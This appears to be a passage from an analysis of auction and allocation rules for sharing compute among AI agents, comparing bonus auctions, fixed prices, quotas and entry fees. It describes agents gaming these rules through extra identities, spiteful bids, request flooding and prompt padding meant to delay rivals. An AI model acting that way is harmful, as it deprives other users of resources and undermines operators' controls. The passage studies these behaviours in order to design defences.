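The auction protects A from B's reports, but B can still harm A by entering under extra identities, even if the operator lowers the bonuses as the number of bidders grows. Suppose B enters eight identities that each bid $12, for a total of ten bidders. Each of B's identities receives a $1.20 bonus. B pays $12 for a slot worth $7 and collects $9.60 in bonuses, for a gain of $4.60. A loses the slot, and its own bonus falls from $2.31 to 19 cents.

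*Probabilistic Mechanism Design in Diffusion Auctions* (2026) describes two kinds of gain, better chances of winning and extra rewards, in auctions that reward buyers for inviting others.

Fixed prices are also vulnerable if they differ between agents. Suppose one of B's identities is offered the slot at $8 and another is later offered it at $3. Even if the slot is worth $10 to B, it may refuse the first offer, hoping that nobody in between will buy. With a fixed order and one common price, waiting can't get B a lower price.

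Copies make no difference under the Kelly rule, because two identities that bid $1.25 each get the same total share, at the same total cost, as one that bids $2.50. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (2026) proves that one honest identity does at least as well as several in a type of auction for bidders with limited budgets. But a rule that resists copies can still be vulnerable to spite, as the Kelly rule is.

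An entry fee can discourage copies. In the random-order example, a second identity raises B's chance of coming before A from one half to two thirds. That increase is worth about 17 cents to a selfish B, but 50 cents to a B with α = 1/2, which also values the harm to A. A fee high enough to deter the spiteful B would violate individual rationality. A refundable deposit avoids this problem, but it deters copies only if the operator can recognise them.

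### Choosing a rule

The table compares the options for one slot and three agents, with values spread evenly between $0 and $12. The value created is what each option would produce if everyone were honest and had one identity.

| Rule | Average value created | Harm through a false report | What copies can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, prices of 7.50, 6 and 0 | $8.34 | Only at a loss | A later, cheaper offer |
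| Random order, common price of 5.46 | $7.91 | Only at a loss | More early places |
| Equal quotas | $6.00 | None | More quota |
| Bonus auction | $9.00 | None | More bonuses |
| Second-price auction | $9.00 | Free if the agent knows rivals' bids | Nothing |

Fixed prices are closest to what providers already do, and they suit an operator that knows roughly what the capacity is worth and is mainly worried about agents harming others at no loss to themselves. A random order treats agents more equally, but only if the operator can count owners instead of agents. The bonus auction also requires the operator to count owners, and it requires a reliable distribution and agents that can't predict one another's bids. An operator that can't identify owners has a reason to prefer a fixed order with a common price, even though the order favours some agents.

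Quotas give each owner a fixed share of the hours, whatever it reports. They protect against spite of any weight, but in this example they create a third less value than an efficient auction would. The operator could recover some of that value by passing unused hours to other agents. But a spiteful agent could then run pointless jobs to keep its hours from a rival, which would cost it nothing if its quota is free.

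Agents often need tools as well as computing time. As *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* explains, an agent alternates between calling a language model and using tools such as a database or web browser. An agent that gets the model but not the database may be unable to continue. Theorem 2 doesn't cover such combinations because it applies to identical units with diminishing values. The operator could sell access to the model and the tool as a single package through a threshold mechanism, but other agents then couldn't use the tool while the buyer was using only the model.

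### Harm outside the mechanism

All of these rules control what agents can do with their reports, and they assume that an agent that wins the slot can use it. If B refuses an offer at $8 and then floods the system with requests, A may buy the slot but be unable to get its job through. No way of setting prices from reports can prevent this, because flooding isn't a report. Agents can also block one another without spite, as they did in Anthropic's job-queue experiment just by trying to get their own work done.

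The queue auction has two such gaps. Harris and colleagues take the contents of each batch as given, so their rule doesn't stop an agent from crowding others out before the bidding starts. Prices depend on the order of requests, not on how long each one takes, so an agent near the front could pad its prompt with useless text and delay everyone behind it without paying more for its place. If the provider also charges by prompt length, the agent pays for the padding, and only weighted spite would give it a reason to do so.

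The operator therefore needs limits alongside the mechanism. It can cap requests per owner, charge for each request, and cut off jobs that hold a tool too long. A cap per agent would achieve little if owners can copy their agents. A dedicated machine removes the shared queue, but it sits idle whenever its owner has no work.
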